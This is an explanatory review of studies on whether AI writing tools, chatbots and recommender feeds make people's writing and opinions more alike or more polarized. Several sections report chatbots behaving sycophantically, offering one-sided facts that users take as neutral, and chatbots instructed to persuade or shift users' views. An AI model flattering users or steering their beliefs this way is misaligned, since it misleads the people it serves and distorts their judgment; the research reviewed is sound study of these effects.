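Experiments on writing rarely last more than an hour. Published texts show changes over years, but without a control group. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Papers for the 2024 meeting were due in September 2023, so the study treats them as the first that could have been written with widely available AI tools.

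The vocabulary of individual papers became more varied. A measure of how long a text runs before its words begin to repeat was 19 percent higher in 2024–2026 than in the three years before. Kosch and colleagues count this as evidence against homogenization, but it measures variety within each paper rather than similarity between papers. If all authors adopted the same richer vocabulary, papers would become more alike even though each one was more varied.

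Their measure of shared phrasing is more relevant. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of them. This share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent in the decade or so before 2021, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39 percent in 2026. ChatGPT can't have started the rise, which began before it was released, and the share returned to its earlier range when authors were probably using AI more than ever. An earlier version of the analysis showed a recent decline in shared phrasing, but the researchers later found that they had been counting the publisher's copyright notice.

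The average style did change a great deal over the same period. Judging by how often papers use common words such as "of" and "the", it shifted more in the decade to 2026 than in any other ten-year period in the conference's history. Most papers evidently moved in the same direction without sharing many more phrases. A reader who noticed only that papers now sound different could easily mistake this shift in the average for a loss of variety.

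Some of the change has already reversed. "Delve", a word widely regarded as a sign of AI writing, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Authors may have learned to avoid it, or newer models may use it less. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23.

Research on other collections of text does report a loss of variety. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review, cites declining variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. The Reddit result deserves some caution, since Liu and Shu showed that changes in comment length can produce a false trend in similarity there. Kosch and colleagues describe an analysis in which Sourati's team examined 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform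 but left the core content the same. That kind of loss would affect people's style more than the claims they make.

### From text to belief

Similar texts are evidence of similar beliefs only if people mean what they submit, and with AI help they sometimes don't. People who worked from ChatGPT's draft in the 2024 experiment were less willing to take responsibility for problems in the result. Kosch and colleagues also cite a study by Draxler and colleagues in which people claimed authorship of AI-generated text that they did not feel they owned.

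It is therefore better to ask people what they think after they finish writing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an experiment with 1,506 people and an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. According to a summary by Kosch and colleagues, the assistant changed both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues.

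The main result of both experiments is that opinions moved, on average, towards the assistant's side. Neither result establishes whether the writers' opinions ended up closer together. The spread would probably shrink if the assistant mainly moved people who had disagreed with it, and grow if people who already leaned its way moved furthest, as Bai and colleagues found with persuasive messages.

A new analysis of existing data might answer this question. Three groups of about 500 people, with ratings that follow a bell curve, would be enough to detect a change of about 13 percent in the standard deviation of the ratings. An assistant that moved everyone a fifth of the way towards its own position would reduce the standard deviation by 20 percent, so an effect of that size should be detectable.

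The effect on a population also depends on how many people use the same assistant. Suppose one assistant raises its users' opinions by half a point while a rival lowers them by half a point. If everyone uses the first, only the mean changes. If half the population uses each, and people's choice of assistant doesn't depend on their starting views, the mean stays the same but the spread widens slightly, as it did when a model pushed people up or down at random. An experiment that assigns people to assistants with opposite leanings can therefore find a clear effect in each group, even though the two effects would largely cancel out in the population's average.

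Jakesch and Williams-Ceci and their colleagues studied deliberately slanted assistants, while the experiments on variety mostly used ordinary assistants and didn't ask about attitudes. A new experiment could give people an ordinary assistant, then measure how similar their arguments are and, a few weeks later, how much their opinions differ. That would show whether people who borrow the same reason from a model come to believe it or forget it after finishing the essay.

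## Do conversations with chatbots bring attitudes together or push them apart?

In one large experiment, chatbots with no instructions to persuade anyone may have pushed people's opinions slightly apart. In another, they pulled people back from their initial leanings. The two experiments covered different subjects and measured polarization differently, so their findings may not conflict.

### Discussing policy with an ordinary chatbot

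In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters, chosen at random, discussed a policy topic such as tax reform, voting rules or how human-like chatbots should be. The rest talked about travel. Everyone rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. In the policy conversations, the only instruction in the system prompt (hidden text that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) was to keep the model's name and maker secret, so the experiment comes close to what people would get if they opened a chatbot and asked to talk an issue through.

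The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes. Individual ratings changed, up or down, by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US policy and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots.

The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, in which samples of citizens read balanced briefing materials, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned experts. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. The travel conversations produced no such pattern. But the spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, rose by 0.11 points on US policy and 0.10 on chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls.

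Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from before to after (p < 0.01), but something other than the chatbots might, such as answering the survey questions. *Rating our certainty* found in experiments that merely asking people how confident they were made their agreement ratings more extreme. The travel group shows how much the ratings would have changed anyway, and the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.07). This comparison is imprecise because only a quarter of the participants were in the travel group. The result weakly suggests that ordinary chatbots widen the spread, and it is not evidence that they have no effect.

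The contrast with the polls is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned people at random to a poll or a chatbot. The polls took place in different years with different participants, who had briefing materials and could listen to experts and people with opposing views. Any of these differences could have brought opinions together. Still, ten minutes with a chatbot did not reproduce the narrowing seen in the polls.

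The partisan gap followed a similar pattern, falling by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) and rising by 0.03 after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.71). The second p-value implies a margin of error of very roughly 0.2 points either way, so the chatbots probably didn't narrow the gap by as much as the polls did. If the SD really rose while the gap between the parties stayed the same, most of the new disagreement must have been among supporters of the same party. Hewitt and colleagues registered the SD analysis in advance as exploratory but added the partisan analysis later.

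The six models had similar effects on people's views. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But participants did rate the models differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities.

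This similarity would matter a great deal for monoculture, because switching to another company's chatbot would not protect a population from a shared influence. But the evidence for it is limited. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a simple comparison of two models on one topic would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. The tests also compared average views, so they could miss a case where two models shift the average equally but one narrows the spread and the other widens it.

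Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the chatbots didn't bring people together as the polls did. A chatbot may tell users what they want to hear more often than a human opponent would. They did not test this explanation.

### Does agreement make people more extreme?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) directly varied how much chatbots agreed with users in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, a second with one told to challenge them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and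 dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

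An agreeable chatbot both tells users they are right and gives them facts that support their side. The third experiment separated these two behaviors. When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked with the agreeable version ended up more extreme than people who talked with the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. The one-sided facts therefore seem to have changed people's attitudes, though praise did make the conversation more enjoyable.

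Selective facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) ask how a Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities correctly in light of evidence, would respond. Suppose a user thinks a policy is 60 percent likely to work, and a chatbot offers three independent facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the policy works as if it doesn't. The user's odds rise from 1.5 to 12, or a probability of 92 percent. A second user starts at 40 percent, gets three equally strong facts against the policy, and falls to 8 percent. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 85, although every fact was true.

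Both users mistakenly treat the facts as a fair sample. If the chatbot could have found three supporting facts for either side, then its finding three for one side is not evidence for that side, and neither user should change their view. Few people are likely to make this correction when they consider the source neutral. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

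Another experiment casts some doubt on how easily chatbots can strengthen opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a trial with 1,968 people. Some discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which was instructed to either strengthen or weaken their views, while others had a non-political conversation. The political conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that GPT-4 could raise it. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. GPT-4 is an older model and the issues were different, but neither clearly explains why attempts to strengthen a view failed. Confidence and position are also separate outcomes, since someone can become less sure of a rating of 9 without changing it.

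### Advice on thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. About 1,500 Americans each made ten of 30 decisions, most of them standard in economics experiments. For example, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, forecast the stock market, worked out a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation.

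People first indicated which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to have no conversation, to talk with an ordinary chatbot, or to talk with a version of the same chatbot that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and the chatbots were based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

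Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Without a chatbot, that gap was 1.03 SDs. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22 SDs, or about a fifth. People who had leaned towards a high answer chose 0.11 SDs lower than they otherwise would have, and people who had leaned towards a low answer chose 0.10 SDs higher. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarization for 25 of the 30 decisions.

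Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent had predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

The ordinary chatbot was still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann used a language model to check which of about 200 possible arguments came up in each conversation. On average, 62 percent of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77 percent, and nearly all of the moderating effect disappeared. The gap was only 0.03 SDs smaller than without a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no change.

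A more sycophantic chatbot therefore left people's attitudes further apart than an ordinary chatbot did, but not further apart than those of people who had no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the drop in polarization to the many arguments the ordinary chatbot still raised against the user's leaning. Users have probably already thought of the main reasons for their own leaning, so the reasons on the other side are more likely to be new to them. Other results fit this account. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked with the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 SDs smaller. They also became 0.12 to 0.14 SDs more certain of their decisions, even as their choices became less polarized. So certainty can evidently rise without extremity, although the two rose together in the experiments on agreeable chatbots.

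Random mistakes may account for part of the reduction in the gap between the two groups. If everyone who leaned towards "yes" would otherwise choose "yes", a chatbot that confused a few of them could only bring the groups' averages closer. Three of the 30 decisions were yes-or-no choices like this. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's stated certainty that a given option was right, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SDs. (The first figure differs slightly from the one above because this analysis adjusts for differences between people and tasks.) The smaller figure is probably safer. However, confusion alone wouldn't explain the improvement in accuracy.

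Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both can be true if people like some agreement but don't want more than the ordinary chatbot already gives them.

### Chatbots built to reduce polarization

Some researchers have given chatbots the goal of moderating people's views. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). GPT-4o then tried to move each person towards 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. It had a list of fact-checked arguments for each side and knew the person's starting position.

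Users of this chatbot ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than users of a control chatbot. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative also shrank, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and did not change in the control group. The shift toward the midpoint was still significant a month later among the 70 percent of participants who completed a second survey. In both groups, most people gave the same answer before and after, so a minority must have produced the average effect.

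Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint because the chatbot would have had nowhere to move them. This makes sense for testing persuasion, but it limits what the experiment shows about a population. A chatbot in general use would also talk with people at the midpoint, who can only stay there or move outwards.

The arguments may have mattered more than the conversation. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a page of text containing the same arguments. The chatbot and the text both brought people significantly closer to the midpoint than before. The text moved them the most, but the differences between the three methods could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no control group that went without persuasion, so it's unclear how much of the movement was regression to the mean.

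In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked 1,035 Americans about gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine on 11-point scales. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme opinion, while a control group talked with it about firefighters. Averaged over all participants, including the control group, opinions moved about 0.6 points towards the midpoint. The counterarguments moved opinions about 0.27 SDs, or roughly 0.3 points, more than the control conversations did. About half the movement among people who heard counterarguments would therefore probably have happened anyway, as one would expect when researchers select each person's most extreme answer and ask again.

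A version of the chatbot that acknowledged users' views and asked questions moderated their opinions by nearly the same amount as a blunt version, with no detectable difference between the two. The friendlier version did make people feel warmer towards others who disagreed with them.

People's feelings about political parties can change without any change in their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarization, the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced this difference by 5.3 points.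 A disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. Participants' own positions did not detectably change, and almost all the effects had disappeared a month later.

A chatbot that argues with people could also entrench their views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises this possibility based on conversations with 336 participants, in which moderates seemed more open to persuasion and people with extreme views sometimes became more fixed in them. The evidence is exploratory, and Walter's results on Ukraine suggest the opposite, since people at both ends of the scale moved three steps towards the centre at similar rates.

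### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in what the chatbot was trying to do, what people discussed with it, and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Chatbot | Subject | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Ordinary | Policy proposals | Chat about travel | SD up by 0.1 points, p = 0.07 against control |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agrees | Divisive political issues | Chat about pets | Extremity up by 2.7 points |
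| Rathje and colleagues | Disagrees | Divisive political issues | Chat about pets | Extremity down by 2.3 points |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | 30 decisions | No chat | Gap between leanings down by 0.22 SDs |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra-sycophantic | 30 decisions | No chat | No clear change in gap |
| Walter | Argues for the midpoint | Support for Ukraine | Chatbot that validates | Distance from midpoint down by 0.39 points |
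| Hruschka and Appel | Disagrees | Each user's most extreme issue | Chat about firefighters | Distance from midpoint down by about 0.3 points |

Differences in the chatbots' instructions explain much of the disagreement. Chatbots that argued against their users generally moderated users' views. More agreeable chatbots left people further apart than less agreeable ones, both on political issues and on the 30 decisions. Results for ordinary chatbots still differ. These chatbots may have pushed opinions slightly further apart on policy proposals, did not significantly increase the extremity of views on gun control, and moderated people's decisions.

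Sycophancy alone explains that remaining difference poorly. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one produced more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Their opening messages also included that leaning, whereas the suggested message in *DeliberationBench* was only a request for the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The chatbots in the decision experiment could therefore have flattered users sooner, yet people moved away from their leanings.

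A better explanation may be that people know much less about some questions than others. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion on how much of $3 to send to a stranger when there is a 10 percent chance of the money being lost on the way, so in three minutes a chatbot can easily mention something the person hadn't considered. But most Americans have already heard the main arguments about guns and abortion.

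The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Conlon and Schwardmann found a larger reduction in the gap when people had initially misunderstood something about the task (0.36 SDs, compared with 0.19), but the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). In Walter's experiments, people who reported learning something new moved further. But the reduction was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions, and for those with and without a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that topics closer to people's identities could produce a different result.

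People's unfamiliarity with the policies could also explain the wider spread in *DeliberationBench*. Many people have probably never thought about biofuels or ranked-choice voting, and might answer 5 for lack of an opinion. If a conversation helps half of them settle on 3 and the other half on 7, the SD rises even though nobody has abandoned a considered view. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check whether people who started at 5 accounted for most of the increase.

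The choice of control group can double an apparent effect. If Rathje and colleagues had compared the agreeable chatbot only with the disagreeable one, and not with a control chat about pets, they would have found a difference in extremity of almost 5 points, and a reader could easily have attributed all of it to sycophancy.

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right than people who used a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more certain, or the other may have made them less certain.

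Walter's control chatbot had instructions to validate people's opinions and strengthen their confidence. If it made their views more extreme, as the agreeable chatbots did in Rathje's experiments, that shift accounts for part of the 0.39-point effect. That part was probably small, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group did not change.

### Three measures of coming together

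Even a perfect experiment could support opposite conclusions about polarization, because studies measure it differently. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people grouped by their initial leaning. Walter measured the average distance from the midpoint of the scale, as did Hruschka and Appel. Hewitt and colleagues used the standard deviation, which depends on distance from the average opinion, wherever that lies on the scale.

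These can diverge, as in the made-up population where half the people are at 3 and lean against a policy, and half are at 7 and lean towards it. The midpoint is 5.

| What the chatbot does | Gap between first leanings | Average distance from midpoint | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Moves everyone to 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes half of each camp switch sides | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Moves 80% of each camp one point inwards and 20% to the end of the scale on their own side | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

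If everyone moves to 9, opinions converge completely but also become more extreme. If half of each camp switches sides, a person's initial leaning no longer predicts their final position, although the population is as divided as before. In the last row, the gap and the average distance fall because most people moderated, but the SD rises because a few moved to the ends of the scale.

Something similar may have happened in *DeliberationBench*. Suppose the SD of ratings on US policy was 3 before the conversations. A rise to 3.11 would add 0.67 to the variance. Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points, so the average squared change was at least 0.94², or 0.88. If the average shift on a typical proposal was less than about 0.4 points, the variance of the changes exceeded 0.67.

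The identity given earlier also holds for ratings before and after a conversation, so the variance rises by the variance of the changes plus twice their covariance with the first ratings. The variance rose by 0.67, which is less than the variance of the changes, so the covariance must be negative. People with high first ratings therefore tended to come down relative to people with low ones, even though the overall spread increased. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, so it doesn't establish that the chatbots moderated anyone. But a rise in the SD does not mean that people generally moved further in the direction they already leaned.

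Similar arithmetic applies to the 30 decisions. If people are evenly split between the two leanings, a gap of 1.03 SDs accounts for about 26 percent of the variance in their choices. The rest comes from differences among people who lean the same way. If the gap shrank by 0.22 SDs and those differences stayed the same, the overall SD would fall by about 5 percent. If the conversations also increased the SD within each group by about 6.5 percent, the overall SD wouldn't change, and a larger increase would make it rise.

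Such an increase is plausible because a chatbot that responds to each person's concerns could lead people with the same leaning to quite different decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their measure and polarization in the whole population can move in opposite directions when far more people lean one way than the other. An ordinary chatbot could therefore weaken the link between people's first leanings and their final opinions while slightly increasing the spread of opinions across the population.

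## What did research on recommender systems find about the spread of beliefs?

Recommender systems are algorithms that choose which products, videos or posts each user sees. They change what people consume far more reliably than what they believe. Most experiments found little or no effect on political attitudes, although two recent ones on the social network X found effects. Very few experiments measured the spread of beliefs.

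The field began with two opposite fears. The first, popularized by Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, was that personalization would expose each user to an ever narrower range of viewpoints. The second was that recommenders would steer everyone to the same few popular items. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) describes research on films that complicates the first fear. People who did not follow recommendations still watched a narrowing range of films, and recommendations could make people's viewing more varied.

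### Variety within a diet and between diets

Both fears can come true, because what each person consumes can become more varied while the differences between people shrink, or the reverse. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues imagine four people who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but everyone consumes the same two, and nobody consumes C or D.

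The effective number described earlier splits in a similar way to the variance. If everyone consumes the same amount, then

effective number for the group = effective number within a diet × effective number of diets

where the number within a diet is the exponential of the average person's Shannon entropy. In the example, the group goes from 4 = 1 × 4 to 2 = 2 × 1. A filter bubble does the reverse. If four people each consumed all four items equally and now each stick to a different one, the group goes from 4 × 1 to 1 × 4. The total is still 4, so sales figures alone would show no change.

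Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how a recommender can concentrate sales. In their simplest model, people buy either a white product or a black one. Without the recommender, each buyer would choose white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more, and buyers accept its suggestion with probability r. White's share of sales settles at p(1 − r) + r if white takes a permanent lead, and at p(1 − r) if black does. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, white ends up with either 89 or 14 percent of sales. Chance in the early purchases determines which product leads, so two populations with the same tastes could end up with opposite majorities.

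They also simulated 50 buyers and 50 products, measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all sales. A standard recommender, which suggests what similar customers bought, raised the coefficient from 0.72 to 0.81 and cut the number of different products per person from 1.67 to 1.47. A version that gave popular products less weight increased the number of products per person to 1.83, but still raised the coefficient slightly, to 0.74, because buyers often discovered the same new products.

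Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment at a large retailer that covered 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Recommendations made sales more concentrated than they were without them, even though they could widen the range of products an individual bought. Niche products sold more in absolute terms but lost market share, because sales of popular products grew even more.

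The music service Spotify got the opposite result. In spring 2019, it showed ten podcast suggestions to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country, and the treatment group saw suggestions based on their own music listening. Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent. Among people who played any podcast, it made individual listening 11.5 percent less diverse, as measured by entropy across 13 categories. A measure of how far these listeners' choices differed from the average rose by 6 percent.

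Whether individual variety fell depends on whom the analysis includes. People who played nothing have an entropy of zero, and personalization turned many of them into listeners, so average entropy across all users rose by 21 percent. Comparing only listeners is also misleading, because personalization changed who listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that their entropy fell by 11.3 percent. A study of chatbots that analysed only people who chose to discuss politics would need a similar correction.

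Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity could explain why their result differs from the retailer's. The comparison group probably matters too. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw a popularity list, which already steers similar people to the same podcasts. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same recommender concentrated sales relative to no recommendations but spread them out relative to a best-seller list, which produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85.

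The content people engage with can also differ from what a feed offers. In the field experiment in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an algorithm offered users content that was less novel than what their peers shared, but the content users engaged with was more novel under the algorithm than under peer sharing.

### YouTube: viewing changes, attitudes hardly do

Podcast categories are a poor proxy for beliefs. Someone who plays only political podcasts, half from each side, has narrow listening habits by Spotify's measure even though they hear both sides equally. Research on YouTube is more relevant because it classifies videos by their political slant.

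Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether recommendations lead people to more partisan videos. For each of 125 real users, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history. One account then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the accounts that copied the users, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of far-right videos.

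For viewers like these, relying on recommendations would narrow the spread of what they watch. But the sample included only centrist to far-right viewers, and the real viewing histories may already include videos that YouTube recommended. The results also come from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they don't show what effect the earlier version had. Because automated accounts have no opinions, the experiment measured only exposure.

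Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the link between viewing and attitudes in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the design. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched up to five videos, starting with one and choosing each later video from four recommendations. A "slanted" algorithm mostly recommended videos on the same side as the last one, while a "balanced" algorithm recommended both sides equally.

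The slanted algorithm changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups. An effect on a small group would resemble model D in the made-up population, where 2 percent of users moved to the extremes and the average did not change.

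Small effects on everyone are also possible. If the four experiments were equal in size and each split its participants evenly between two algorithms, each could reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations (SDs) in average attitude, or a change of 8 or 9 percent in the SD. Adjusting for participants' first answers would make smaller effects detectable. An effect of 0.03 SDs from five videos would probably still go unnoticed, and nobody knows whether such effects add up over years of viewing.

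A longer experiment on YouTube itself also changed viewing without changing attitudes. Yu, Haroon and colleagues recruited 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for a month (*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, 2024). For two weeks, some people's extensions played balanced news videos in a hidden tab, so that YouTube's algorithm would register an interest in news. These users got more news recommendations and watched more news, and their viewing became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. The extra news had no effect on the accuracy of their beliefs, their political participation or their feelings about the other party.

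### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took part in experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. On Facebook, this had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* For several years, this was the best-known evidence that feeds matter less than people feared.

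A newer experiment suggests that the result may not mean what it seemed to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, February 2026), Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their policy priorities 4.7 percentage points in a conservative direction, according to Timothy Graham, a communication researcher in Australia. Their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump also became more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

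The accounts people follow may explain this asymmetry. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the algorithm appeared to promote conservative posts and demote posts from traditional media, and people using it became more likely to follow conservative accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts people follow, so they would still see these new accounts after switching the algorithm off. Most Facebook users in 2020 had presumably used its algorithm for years. If Facebook's algorithm also changes which accounts people follow, the Meta experiment could find no effect from turning it off even if turning it on had once changed people's views.

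In the X experiment, average attitudes moved but polarization and partisanship did not change significantly. This looks like the whole population shifting in one direction, but it doesn't establish that the standard deviation of opinion on each policy stayed the same.

Another experiment on X changed how people felt about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in 1,256 volunteers' feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party and people who saw fewer felt warmer, explains Walter Quattrociocchi, one of two outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. The shift was about two degrees on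 a "feeling thermometer", a change that normally takes about three years. The other expert, Daniel Gayo Avello, points out that the volunteers all used X through a web browser during a heated campaign, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Quattrociocchi thinks the experiment helps explain why the evidence is mixed. In his view, changing the political slant of what people see often does little, but changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. Platforms can reduce exposure to hostility without obviously making the service worse. In a 2026 experiment on the social network Bluesky, two alternatives to engagement-based ranking showed users less contentious material while keeping their experience positive, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

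| Experiment | Exposure | Average attitude | Spread or polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Less partisan when following recommendations | Not measured | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided viewing | Little or no change | No detectable polarizing effect |
| Yu and colleagues | More news, from more balanced sources | No effect | No effect on feelings between parties |
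| Facebook, 2020 | Chronological feed replaced the algorithm | No measurable effect | No significant effect |
| X, algorithm switched on | More conservative posts, less traditional media | More conservative | No significant effect |
| X, hostile posts moved | More or less hostility | About two degrees colder or warmer towards the other party | Hostility between parties rose or fell accordingly |

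Entries in the last column mostly concern feelings about parties or movement towards extremes, not how far apart people's opinions are. Simulations can measure that distance directly. *OpenIIR* (2026), a platform for simulating search and recommendation, calculates the variance of opinion across artificial users under three kinds of ranking. But, as in Burn-Murdoch's analysis, the result depends heavily on an assumed rule for how far people's opinions move.

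### An experiment with consensus as the outcome

One experiment with real people made the variance of opinion a main outcome. Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen published the final version as *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). The detailed figures here come from their earlier version (2024), and the 2026 abstract repeats its main conclusions.

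About 500 Americans first voted on 72 posts, which made short arguments about six topics. They could upvote, downvote or pass on each post. They upvoted 57 percent of posts that agreed with their existing views and 24 percent of those that disagreed. Posts that a classifier rated as more toxic received more votes, counting both upvotes and downvotes.

About 1,000 new participants, half of them liberal and half conservative, then rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts, and rated it again. The votes from the first stage determined which posts they saw.

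| Ranking | Posts that a liberal participant saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most upvotes and downvotes from everyone |
| Personalized engagement | Most upvotes from liberals |
| Bridging | Most even ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most conservative upvotes plus liberal passes |

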